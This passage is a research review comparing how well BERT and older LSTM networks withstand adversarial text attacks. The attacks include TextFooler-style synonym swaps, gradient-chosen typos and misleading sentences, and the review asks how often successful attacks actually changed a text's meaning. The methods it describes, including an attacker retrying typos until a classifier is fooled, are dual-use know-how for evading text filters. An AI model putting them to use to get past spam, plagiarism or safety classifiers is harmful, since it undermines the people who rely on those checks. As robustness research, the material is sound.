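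Most of the drop in accuracy came from choosing the right words to replace. When Jin and colleagues repeated the attack on BERT, altering the same share of words but picking them at random, accuracy was 68.3% instead of 11.5% on MR and 80.8% instead of 12.5% on news topics. They didn't run this control on the older networks, so we can't tell whether BERT's advantage over them is larger when the words are picked at random.

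The altered texts also usually fooled only the network they were made to attack. BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled the LSTM, and the LSTM correctly classified 85.1% of those that had fooled BERT. A fair comparison therefore has to attack each network separately, because texts made to fool one will usually make the other look robust.

Chen, Ji and Evans, in *How Vulnerable are Pre-trained Language Models?*, attacked each network separately, using the genetic algorithm that Alzantot and colleagues had tried on an LSTM. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the wrong label with at least 70% confidence. BERT resisted better than an LSTM, but the size of its lead depended on which data they used. When they attacked the models on the same data they had used for validation, the attack succeeded on 93.5% of film reviews against the LSTM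 and 45.5% against BERT. With separate data, the rates were 36.75% and 27.0%, so BERT's lead shrank from 48 points to less than 10. Using separate data lowered the success rate against the LSTM more than switching to BERT did. Chen and colleagues suggest that the second pair of models was less confident in general, which would make the 70% threshold harder to reach.

### Fixed edits in the 2020 stress tests

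*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) applied fixed edits to the test data instead of searching for harmful ones. It compared the large versions of RoBERTa, XLNet and BERT with older systems built on LSTMs. For MultiNLI, one edit put a single typo in the second sentence of each pair. Two others ended that sentence with an obviously true phrase, either "and true is true" or "and false is not true". None of these three edits changes the correct answer.

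| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | One typo | "and true is true" | "and false is not true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 85.3 | 64.3 | 59.0 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 60.0 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 79.5 | 61.2 | 57.3 |
| Stacked LSTM | 74.2 | 51.1 | 47.2 | 39.5 |
| Plain LSTM | 70.2 | 65.0 | 57.0 | 51.4 |

The pre-trained models have the best scores in every column, but they were also much more accurate on unedited text. A typo reduced BERT's accuracy by 7.6% relative to its score on unedited text, and the plain LSTM's by 7.4%. Adding "and true is true" reduced BERT's accuracy by 29% and the plain LSTM's by 19%. Part of this difference arises because always giving the most common answer would score about 35%, so a weaker model has less accuracy to lose. Of the accuracy above that level, BERT kept 87% after a typo and the plain LSTM kept 85%. After the added phrase, BERT kept 51% and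 the plain LSTM kept 62%. BERT was therefore about as robust as the plain LSTM to a typo, and less robust to the phrase.

The stacked LSTM, which had won a competition on this task, beat the plain LSTM on clean text but did worse on all three edits in the table. Higher accuracy on clean text therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, even within one family of networks.

When Aspillaga and colleagues instead added "and true is true" five times to the first sentence of each pair, BERT's accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 83.7%, while the plain LSTM's fell to 49.7%. So the pre-trained models could disregard filler in one position but not in another.

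They had a clearer advantage in question answering. The systems had to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, and the score is the percentage of answers that match exactly. Aspillaga and colleagues corrupted every word of the passage, using the five kinds of noise that Belinkov and Bisk had used on translation systems. Real misspellings cut BERT's score from 82.5 to 47.7, a loss of 42%, and that of Match-LSTM, an older system, from 60.8 to 19.7, a loss of 68%. One wrong key in every word lowered BERT's score to 23.1 and Match-LSTM's to 9.4. Shuffling all the letters of every word left both systems near 5.

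Adding a misleading sentence to the end of the passage also lowered the newer models' scores by less. For example, one question asks which quarterback played in a Super Bowl at age 38, and the added sentence gives another quarterback's jersey number in a made-up "Champ Bowl". Such sentences lowered BERT's score by 22% and Match-LSTM's by 51%.

### Typos and other small errors

The comparison least favourable to BERT comes from *Adv-BERT*, the study that placed typos in the words with the largest gradients. It chose typos against BERT, then tested the same misspelled sentences on networks that read GloVe vectors in order, much as an LSTM does. With one typo per sentence, accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.9% to 70.3% for BERT and from 85.4% to 79.0% for the GloVe network. With up to five typos, BERT's accuracy was 53.6%, barely better than guessing, and the GloVe network's was 75.8%.

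The comparison favored the GloVe network, because nobody searched for the typos that would harm it most. TextFooler's results show how much such a search can matter. The procedure also stopped adding typos to a sentence once BERT got it wrong, so the GloVe network received many sentences with fewer typos than the limit allowed. The experiment shows that typos can hurt BERT badly while hardly affecting an older network, but it can't show which network is more robust.

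Typos did even more damage in question answering. One typo in a randomly chosen word of the question cut BERT's exact-match score from 80.4 to 35.6, and one in the word with the largest gradient cut it to 23.6. Aspillaga and colleagues had to swap letters in every word of the passage to bring a larger BERT model down to 33.8. A question has few words, and the model needs them to locate the answer. Some of the damage may also come from the procedure, which tries several typos on the chosen word and keeps the most harmful one.

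Kumar and colleagues replaced randomly chosen characters in each text with those on neighbouring keys, without using a search, and measured BERT's F1 score, which, like accuracy, has a maximum of 1. On IMDB reviews, it fell from 0.93 to 0.79 with 5% of characters replaced and to 0.62 with 10%. On one-sentence reviews, it fell from 0.89 to 0.80 and then to 0.70. The correlation between BERT's and human ratings of the similarity between two sentences also fell, from 0.89 to 0.75 and then to 0.65.

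Kumar and colleagues added the typos before splitting the data into training and test sets, so BERT did badly even after fine-tuning on text with the same rate of errors. But typos in 5% of characters put more than 40 misspelled words in an average IMDB review, far more than most people would write. They also tested no older network, so their results show that BERT is sensitive to heavy noise, but not that an LSTM would have done any better.

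Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, made a more controlled comparison, though again without a network that lacked language pre-training. They tried seven character edits and seven word edits on five tasks. Their models were BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo, an LSTM-based model that builds each word's vector from its letters. ELMo's makers had pre-trained it on ordinary text, as BERT's did. With at most one edit per text, character edits caused these average losses, in points:

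| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions | 15.8 | 17.1 | 16.6 | 8.8 |
| Judging sentiment | 17.4 | 18.4 | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Finding names | 12.2 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Rating similarity | 9.8 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 9.2 |
| Answering questions | 12.2 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 7.8 |

ELMo's scores fell least on every task. Its clean scores were lower than the Transformers', but on question classification it overtook BERT after a character edit, averaging 76% to BERT's 75%. Moradi and Samwald attribute this to its letter-based input. The finding seems at odds with Gao and colleagues' earlier attack, in which a letter-based convolutional network lost almost half its accuracy. But that network had no language pre-training, and the attack selected which words to misspell.

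ELMo had no consistent advantage on word edits and did much worse when words were out of order. On question classification, reordering a few words cut its score from 84.8 to 62.9, while XLNet's fell only from 92.0 to 83.1. XLNet's pre-training on shuffled prediction orders may have helped. Synonyms hurt BERT more than the other models on that task, cutting its score from 90.4 to 65.7, while RoBERTa's fell to 73.2 and ELMo's to 75.1.

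Common misspellings were the most harmful character edit for all four models. They cut BERT's score on question classification to 58.4, while a random extra letter cut it only to 77.4. Aspillaga and colleagues instead found that real misspellings did less harm than any of the artificial noise. The two studies took their misspellings from different sources and tested different tasks.

ELMo is an LSTM with language pre-training. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) covers the reverse case, Transformers trained only to translate. It reports attacks on Transformers and LSTMs that translate Czech, German and French into English, with the loss of translation quality measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Among systems that read whole words, the loss from swapping letters was 24 to 25 points for the LSTMs and 22 to 23 for the Transformers. When words were replaced with near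 neighbours, the LSTMs lost only 15 to 16 points, but the Transformers lost 19 to 21. The Transformer design alone did not make these systems better at handling word swaps. If BERT handles them better than an LSTM does, the reason is probably its pre-training or its size.

### Unfamiliar text and wrong labels

Two studies that often come up in this debate tested models on unedited text. One, *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020), studied natural shifts in text by training models on one kind of text and testing them on another, using seven datasets. For example, a model might learn from short reviews by film critics and then classify long reviews by ordinary viewers, or learn from reviews of American restaurants and then classify reviews of Japanese ones.

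The pre-trained Transformers usually lost less performance than the older models, which included LSTMs, convolutional networks and models based on simple word counts. When the source of the text changed, an LSTM's performance at rating sentence similarity fell by more than 35%, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. A BERT model trained on telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

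Larger versions of BERT and of a related model, ALBERT, lost as much performance as smaller ones when the text changed, so size alone didn't help. More varied pre-training data did seem to help. RoBERTa lost less than the large BERT model, and the amount and variety of their data is one of the biggest differences between them. This evidence is only suggestive, because RoBERTa's training differed in other ways too. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation either. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that one version of the GloVe word vectors used about 840 billion tokens, while BERT's pre-training used about 3 billion.

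They deliberately left out attacks because they thought adversarial examples often have little to do with performance in practice. Their results are good evidence that pre-training helps a model with unfamiliar text that wasn't written to fool it, but don't show that it helps against an attacker. Jin and colleagues' results show how badly BERT can do under attack.

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, reached a less favourable conclusion about pre-training, but their "noisy data" consisted of wrong labels. They flipped a share of the training labels, marking some favourable reviews as unfavourable and vice versa, and left the test reviews unchanged. According to their summary, flipping 30% of the labels reduced average accuracy from 86.3% to 82.9% for the LSTMs and from 94.3% to 80.4% for the Transformers.

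Mishra and colleagues' results for individual models look better for the Transformers. With 30% of the labels flipped, the large BERT model scored 88.0% and RoBERTa 88.7%, while the two LSTMs scored 81.7% and 82.9%. Only the smaller BERT model fell behind, at 80.4%, the same figure the summary gives for Transformers as a group. Mishra and colleagues are right that the LSTMs lost fewer points, but the large Transformers still made fewer errors. Learning from wrong labels is also a different problem from reading altered words, so the study bears only indirectly on typos and synonym swaps.

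### Comparisons since 2025

Recent studies still find that BERT is easy to attack, but few include an older network. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) list an undefended BERT model's accuracy on IMDB reviews as 92.1% before TextFooler and 10.3% after, close to the 13.6% that Jin and colleagues found. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* compares BERT with a convolutional network and an LSTM, and all three lost substantial accuracy under three word-substitution attacks. In the most successful attack, the study's new genetic algorithm cut accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, though it changed nearly twice as many words as the other two attacks.

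*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) tested attacks on a different task, detecting biased language. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy at spotting gender bias from 78.0% to 26.0%, a success rate of 66.7%. A2T, which uses gradients to find important words, had a success rate of only 25.4%. Fine-tuning BERT on hate speech before training it on gender bias raised its accuracy without attacks to 80.8%, but also raised A2T's success rate to 33.0%. Fine-tuning it first on political bias lowered A2T's success rate to 19.0%. Across BERT and other models, including RoBERTa, GPT-2, Gemma and Phi, the paper found that this extra training often made models easier to attack, and that the effect was smaller in larger models.

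*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports a success rate of 93.75% for TextFooler against BERT, but 0% for attacks on two of BERT's successors, RoBERTa and Flan-T5 (a Google model trained to follow instructions).

The samples are too small to show that BERT and its successors resisted these edits better than older networks. Gidatkar and colleagues tested BERT on 100 short film reviews. It classified only 48 correctly, about what guessing would achieve with two labels, whereas the BERT model in *Adv-BERT* scored 92.9% on similar reviews. TextFooler then reversed 45 of the 48. RoBERTa classified seven of 20 items correctly, and the attack failed on all seven. An attack that normally succeeds 35% of the time would still fail on all seven about one time in twenty. A summary table in the same paper gives RoBERTa's accuracy before the attack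 as 20% instead of 35%, which would leave only four items to attack.

The tests differed in task and attack as well as in model. Gidatkar and colleagues report that RoBERTa answered questions while BERT classified reviews. They attacked RoBERTa with BERTAttack, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words, and Flan-T5 with TextFooler. Flan-T5 was right on only 35% of its items before the attack. At such low accuracy, a 0% attack success rate may have nothing to do with robustness, because a model that gave the same answer to every input would get some items right by luck and no edit could change its answer.

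## How many successful synonym attacks had changed the meaning?

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimated in *BERT is Robust!* that, by a strict standard, 96% to 99% of successful attacks on BERT by four word-swapping methods had changed the text's meaning. An attack should count only if a careful reader would still give the original answer. If the new wording turns praise into a complaint, a model that changes its answer is correct. The success rates in the previous section therefore overstate how often BERT was wrong.

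### Four conditions for a fair edit

Morris and colleagues grouped the constraints that an altered text may have to meet into four kinds. For each kind, they gave an altered version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that broke the constraint.

| Constraint | Requirement | A line that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text still means the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
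| Grammar | The edit adds no errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Few characters change | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks unaltered | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

A text can break one constraint and satisfy the others. "Winter's day" changes the meaning but is still grammatical, and the badly misspelled line keeps its original meaning. Which constraints matter depends on the attacker. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar. Someone who alters a pirated book to get it past a filter doesn't need to hide the changes, because the readers know about them.

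Almost every attacker tries to preserve a text's meaning, but only as a proxy for preserving its correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Conversely, calling a film a "documentary" changes what a review says about it, but not whether the review is favourable.

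### What people thought of the altered texts

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning, grammar and the label a person would choose. Morris and colleagues checked 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset. Ten online workers saw each altered text beside the original and rated from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning. The pass mark was an average of 4, or "agree". TextFooler's attacks on BERT averaged 3.28, and the genetic algorithm's attacks on an LSTM averaged 2.70.

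The wording of the question affects the result. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two texts "similar" when most of the words are the same, even if the meaning differs. Their own question avoids this problem, but the judges still often disagreed, with only about five of the ten choosing the most popular rating on average.

Some of the altered texts clearly needed a new label. In one favourable review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In another, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals". BERT classified both altered reviews as unfavourable, as most people would.

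LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic algorithm's. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, the number of times "a" came before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294. When people saw a mixture of original one-sentence reviews and TextFooler's versions, they could tell which was which 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

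Hauser and colleagues asked workers to rate individual swaps instead of whole texts. They tested TextFooler, the saliency-ranked attack by Ren and colleagues, and two attacks that use BERT to suggest replacements, BERT-Attack and BAE. For each attack, workers saw 100 swaps, each in a short context, and rated them from 1 to 7. A swap passed if its average rating was above 5, where 5 meant "somewhat agree" that the meaning is the same. The pass rates were 24% for TextFooler, 13% for Ren and colleagues' attack, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

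Most attacks make several swaps, and one bad swap is enough to spoil the text. If q is the share of swaps that pass and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that make i swaps, then

share of attacks that keep the meaning ≈ Σ_i p(i) × q^i.

If each swap has a probability q = 0.24 of keeping the meaning, an attack that makes two swaps keeps it 5.8% of the time, and one that makes four keeps it 0.3% of the time. Using the actual numbers of swaps, Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1% of BAE's kept the meaning.

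The formula treats the swaps as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate generous, because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one separately. But their standard, which the "documentary" swap would probably fail, is also stricter than asking whether the correct answer stayed the same.

*From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used a looser standard, which counted an altered text as valid if it kept its correct label and the meaning of the part that determines the label. Even so, annotators found that only 25.5% of BERT-Attack's texts and 20.0% of those from a synonym attack were valid.

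### Why automatic checks missed the changes

Synonym attacks can change the meaning of a text partly because they use synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. Ren and colleagues' attack took its synonyms from WordNet, a database that lists them separately for each sense, but it ignored these distinctions. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" could replace "recommend", but "urge" and "advocate" belong to a different sense. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 26,600 of the attack's swaps in news items. Only 20.2% used a synonym for the right sense, while 75.4% used one for a different sense. Most of the rest changed the form of the word, such as its tense.

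Word vectors, which TextFooler uses, were a worse source of substitutes. Chiang and Lee found that a word's 30 nearest neighbours included, on average, 0.22 synonyms for the right sense and 1.01 for other senses. About 27 of the 30 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word. A few of those 27 may be usable, because WordNet doesn't list every acceptable substitute, but the examples they print are mostly unrelated words.

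A second program is supposed to reject swaps that change the meaning by comparing the altered text with the original. These programs give high scores to any two texts that share most of their words. Chiang and Lee found that replacing words with their antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even when they used random common words as replacements, the average score stayed above roughly 0.80, and many attacks set their minimum score at 0.85 or lower.

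Hauser and colleagues found another flaw in TextFooler's check. It compared each new version with the previous version, not with the original, so the text could drift further with every swap. Always comparing with the original, while keeping the same minimum score, was alone enough to cut the success rate against BERT from 85.0% to 25.0% on news items and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews.

### BERT under stricter rules

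Morris and colleagues built TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler with the same search method. To set its minimum similarity scores, they asked people to judge pairs of words and pairs of passages, and found the scores at which the average person agreed that the meaning was the same. These were 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They give TextFooler's own minimum for words as 0.5, lower than the 0.7 in Jin and colleagues' description. TFAdjusted also rejects any edit in which LanguageTool finds a new error.

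The table shows the percentage of attacks on BERT that succeeded. The last three columns show the results after Morris and colleagues removed one of the strict checks and kept the other two.

| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | No word check | No sentence check | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 | 22.9 | 5.8 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 | 28.7 | 11.6 |
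| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 | 31.2 | 9.0 |
| MultiNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | 82.7 | 44.4 | 15.4 |

The word check mattered most, because without it the attack on IMDB reviews was as successful as the original TextFooler. The grammar check made almost no difference. With all three checks, average ratings for preserved meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR, and people identified the altered MR reviews only 58.8% of the time.

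A better search couldn't make up for the stricter rules. When Morris and colleagues gave the genetic algorithm the same checks, its success rate on MR was 12.0%, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's search, but it needed 4,432 queries per text instead of 27. TextFooler's higher published success rate therefore came from looser rules rather than a better search.

Hauser and colleagues object that a minimum of 0.9 also rejects many lower-scoring swaps that people accepted, which would make BERT look more robust than it is. With minimums of 0.7 for words and 0.85 for sentences, their corrected TextFooler succeeded on 22.5% of news items and 42.6% of Yelp reviews. Raising the minimums to 0.8 and 0.90 cut these rates to 7.5% and 11.1%. BERT's measured robustness therefore depends heavily on the minimums chosen.

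Chiang and Lee object that many of the surviving edits are still bad. Word vectors tend to be more similar for different forms of the same word than for true synonyms, so requiring a high minimum similarity favours swaps like "recommends" for "recommend". The grammar checker, LanguageTool, should catch these but often doesn't. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct news texts, it found 0.97 errors per text. TFAdjusted's texts contain no new errors that LanguageTool can detect, but they may contain many that a person would notice.

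Morris and colleagues also trained BERT on each kind of altered text. From 9,595 MR training reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 successful attacks and TFAdjusted 825. Adding TextFooler's texts to the training set slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Averaged over five training runs, neither set made BERT significantly more robust to either attack. Jin and colleagues had reported that such training improved robustness, but Morris and colleagues found large differences between runs, so a single run could have shown a gain by luck.

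Hauser and colleagues later tried the same method with far more data and got mixed results. Adding about 103,000 TextFooler attacks to the news training set cut the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 56.2%, but adding about 179,000 to the Yelp training set didn't help at all.

### An older network under the same rules

TFAdjusted's low success rates show that TextFooler's rules were loose, but not that pre-training made BERT robust. Morris and colleagues ran the strict attack only on BERT, and an older network might have resisted it just as well.

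Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, attacked BERT and an LSTM under identical rules. They took replacement words from word vectors, WordNet and HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into basic units. Every swap had to keep the part of speech, and every altered text had to score at least 0.9 for similarity to the original. Swaps from the word vectors also had to score at least 0.9 for word similarity. The table gives attack success rates when the search ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does.

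| Source of replacements | Yelp, BERT | Yelp, LSTM | MR, BERT | MR, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 33.7 | 49.1 | 17.0 | 36.2 |
| WordNet | 54.3 | 75.3 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| HowNet | 91.9 | 95.2 | 53.6 | 80.2 |

Yoo and colleagues tried ten variants of the search on two datasets, with three sources of words. BERT resisted better in all 60 comparisons.

BERT's lead over the LSTM was also larger with word vectors than under TextFooler's loose rules. Jin and colleagues' figures for TextFooler work out to success rates on MR of about 87% against BERT and 96% against an LSTM, a gap of roughly 10 points. With word vectors, the gap is 19 points. On Yelp, it grows from about 5 points to 15. The comparison is rough because each study trained its own models. A simple explanation for the larger gaps is that an attack that can use almost any word succeeds against both networks nearly every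 time, which leaves little room for a difference.

The similarity check for the word-vector and HowNet attacks, BERTScore, uses a BERT-type model, so it might have biased the results by rejecting the edits most likely to cause errors in BERT. But BERT's lead was just as large in the WordNet attacks, which used a different check.

This is better evidence for BERT's advantage than the original TextFooler results. But nobody rated these altered texts for meaning, and Chiang and Lee's findings suggest that many of the WordNet swaps used the wrong sense of the word. BERT also differs from the LSTM in size and design, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of its lead comes from pre-training.

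### Natural and unnatural texts

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so some researchers have used a model instead. *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) trained a BERT classifier to tell altered texts from originals. It then repeated several attacks, accepting an altered text only if the classifier put the probability of alteration below 50%. The table shows success rates on MR without and with this limit. ELECTRA is a relative of BERT.

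| Model attacked | DeepWordBug (misspellings) | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.2 → 8.5 | 80.5 → 35.2 | 84.7 → 13.9 |
| RoBERTa | 83.8 → 10.4 | 67.6 → 36.3 | 73.7 → 17.4 |
| ELECTRA | 79.4 → 7.9 | 63.6 → 33.6 | 70.8 → 14.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models are more robust than earlier attacks suggested. However, the detector was trained on examples of these same attacks, so the limit rules out text that looks like their usual output and was bound to reduce their success to some extent. The detector also measures whether a text looks altered, not whether its meaning has changed. The limit lowered the success of misspelling attacks most, although readers can usually tell which word was meant. Because the study tested no older networks, it doesn't show that pre-trained models handle natural-looking attacks better than an LSTM would.

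In *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, the same group (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) then trained a more general detector on four attacks and found that it also recognised the output of three others. It caught "couldn't have done any best", which had passed checks on similarity, grammar and the number of words changed. But TextFooler still succeeded against BERT without being detected on 36% to 45% of texts, depending on the dataset. Wang and colleagues argue that these undetected attacks are the real danger.

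Many attacks also depended on exact wording. When the defender replaced a random quarter of the words in each query with synonyms before passing it to BERT, accuracy under TextFooler on a set of short film reviews rose from 36.2% to 74.5%. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by about two points.

Texts that are too unnatural for a fair test can still be useful for training. In the first of the two studies, adding randomly chosen synonym swaps to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.4% to 87.1%. Using only altered versions flagged by the detector as unnatural raised it to 88.3%. ELECTRA, which started at 90.1%, gained only 0.3 points from the flagged texts.

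### Attackers who don't need good grammar

A spammer's message doesn't have to be well written as long as people understand it. Chen, Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a review containing the typos "chancs" and "takke". A filter for fluency or similarity might reject the review, even though its meaning is clear and real people make such mistakes. RobTest, the researchers' testing toolkit, therefore allows visible edits.

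To find out how much a text can be edited before attacks stop being valid, Chen, Gao and colleagues had three annotators vote on 50 successful attacks for each kind and amount of editing. The table shows the percentage judged valid. The amounts are shares of characters for typos and of words for the other edits.

| Edit | 5% altered | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 96 | 94 | 26 | 6 |
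| Synonyms from a database | 44 | 32 | 20 | 14 |
| Words suggested by a language model | 46 | 44 | 32 | 20 |
| Changed word endings | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

More than half of the synonym attacks were invalid even when they changed only 5% of the words. The amount of editing predicted validity better than filters for grammar, fluency and sentence similarity, which did poorly at separating valid texts from invalid ones. RobTest therefore tests a model at several levels of editing and gives the lightest level half the weight in the final score.

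The typo results show that some attacks succeed without changing the meaning. On short film reviews, RoBERTa's accuracy was 95.3% on clean text and averaged 90.1% with random typos in 5% of the characters. But Chen, Gao and colleagues made at least 100 such versions of each review, and RoBERTa classified every version correctly for only 35.5% of the reviews. Since annotators judged 96% of successful typo attacks at this level valid, most of these failures were probably real errors. An attacker who can keep trying different typos could therefore fool RoBERTa on most reviews without making them hard to understand.

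## What in pre-training could make a model tolerate altered words?

Pre-training might lead a model to infer a damaged word from its context, recognize an altered form that appeared in its training text, rely less on any single word, or rebuild the original word from fragments in its early layers. One model could do all of these, so evidence for one explanation doesn't count against the others. Most of the detailed evidence comes from decoders such as Meta's Llama models, not from BERT. Nearly all of it concerns damaged spelling, and much less is known about synonyms.

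### Inferring a word from its context

BERT's pre-training consists largely of filling in blanked-out words. A misspelled word is partly a blank, so the same skill should help with it. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, from 1996, describes the recovery of misspelled text as a noisy-channel problem. The writer's intended word passes through an error-prone process, such as typing, and comes out as a string. The reader sees the string and has to work out the word. If the chance of each typo depends only on the word, Bayes' rule gives

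P(word | string, context) ∝ P(string | word) × P(word | context).

The first factor on the right is the chance that someone who meant this word would type this string. The second is the chance of this word appearing in this context. The probability of each candidate word is the product of its two factors, divided by the sum of these products over all the candidates.

Suppose a review contains the sentence "The film has a strong caat and a clever script". The writer may have meant "cast" and hit a neighbouring key, "cat" and doubled a letter, or "coat" and hit a distant key. The probabilities below are invented.

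| Word | P(string given word) | P(word given context) | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cast | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 98.4% |
| cat | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.0000008 | 1.6% |
| coat | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.02% |

Based on spelling alone, "cat" is the best guess because it is four times as likely as "cast" to produce this string. But "cast" fits the context 250 times better, so it is much more likely overall. In "She fed the caat", the context would favour "cat" instead.

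A language model need not do this calculation explicitly. Pre-training rewards good predictions, and a network's predictions can roughly agree with Bayes' rule without the network storing either factor. BERT's training trains the model on the second factor directly but on the first only crudely. It replaces about 1.5% of tokens with random ones and makes the model predict the originals, but a random token seldom looks like the word it replaced.

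Psychologists use the same formula to explain how people understand faulty sentences. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) traces this use to Levy (2008) and Gibson and colleagues (2013). *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) applies the formula explicitly, using a language model to estimate the probability of each sentence the writer might have intended and the number of edits to approximate the chance of the error. The results helped predict how acceptable people find sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sound fine at first but make no sense.

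The formula also shows that context can't help when the possible words all fit the sentence. "The acting was terrible" and "The acting was terrific" are both ordinary sentences, so if a typo makes the last word ambiguous, the rest of the sentence doesn't resolve it. A word matters most to a sentiment classifier when the surrounding text doesn't already indicate the sentiment, and attacks such as DeepWordBug misspell the words that matter most.

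In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) tested how well BERT can identify a word from context alone. They looked for words that become identical when the letters between the first and last are sorted alphabetically, such as "form" and "from". They blanked out these words in 2.6 million sentences from a large collection of British English and had BERT score the possible originals. The right word scored highest 96.6% of the time. This rose to 97.0% when they sorted all the letters of each word, which makes many more words identical.

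This test was easy in some ways, because the rest of each sentence was undamaged and BERT only had to choose among a few candidates, which often had very different uses. Even so, it was right only 39% of the time on "spectre" and "sceptre". Such ambiguous spellings are rare, though. Only 1,372 of the collection's 1.09 million distinct words share their first letter, last letter and inner letters with another word, so the spelling of a scrambled word usually leaves just one candidate.

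Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, found much less sign that models use context. They scrambled the inner letters of long words, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for instance, and replaced some or all of the surrounding words with underscores. They then compared a Llama model's vector at the end of the scrambled word with its vector for the correct word, using a similarity score that is 1 if the two vectors point the same way. By the final layer, the score was close to 1 with a quarter of the inner letters scrambled and about 0.5 with all of them scrambled. Removing the context barely changed either result.

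One reason context helped so little may be that every test word had at least ten letters. "Relatinioshp" can hardly be anything but "relationship", so the first factor in Bayes' rule is enough to identify the word. But that doesn't explain the result for fully scrambled words, where a score of 0.5 left plenty of room for improvement. Llama is also a decoder, and an encoder such as BERT might gain more from context.

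Context can also override the literal meaning of a sentence that has no typos. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), ChatGPT read implausible sentences like "The mother gave the candle the daughter" non-literally 92% of the time, as if the daughter had received the candle. People often do the same, probably because they assume the writer left out "to". Vicuna, a smaller open model, didn't show the human pattern. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini misread implausible sentences as plausible more often when they had to do a second task at the same time. This tendency helps when a word is missing or misspelled but causes errors when the writer meant something unusual.

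### Typos in the training text

Text from the web contains typos, dialect spellings and rare synonyms. A model trained on many uses of "definately" in place of "definitely" can learn the misspelling as it learns any other word, so it doesn't need to correct it first.

Sperduti and Moreo trained three small BERT models from scratch on English Wikipedia. They left the text unchanged for the first model. For the second, they alphabetically sorted the inner letters of every word of four letters or more, so that "people" always became "pelope". For the third, they sorted all the letters of those words. The average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, were 0.712 for normal text, 0.675 for sorted inner letters and 0.694 for fully sorted words. With four times as much training, the model with sorted inner letters reached 0.709, almost the same as the model trained on normal text,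 but the model with fully sorted words didn't improve.

A model can learn odd spellings nearly as well as normal ones if they appear often and in a consistent form in its training text. Common misspellings do, but most random typos are rare or absent because each word can be mistyped in so many ways.

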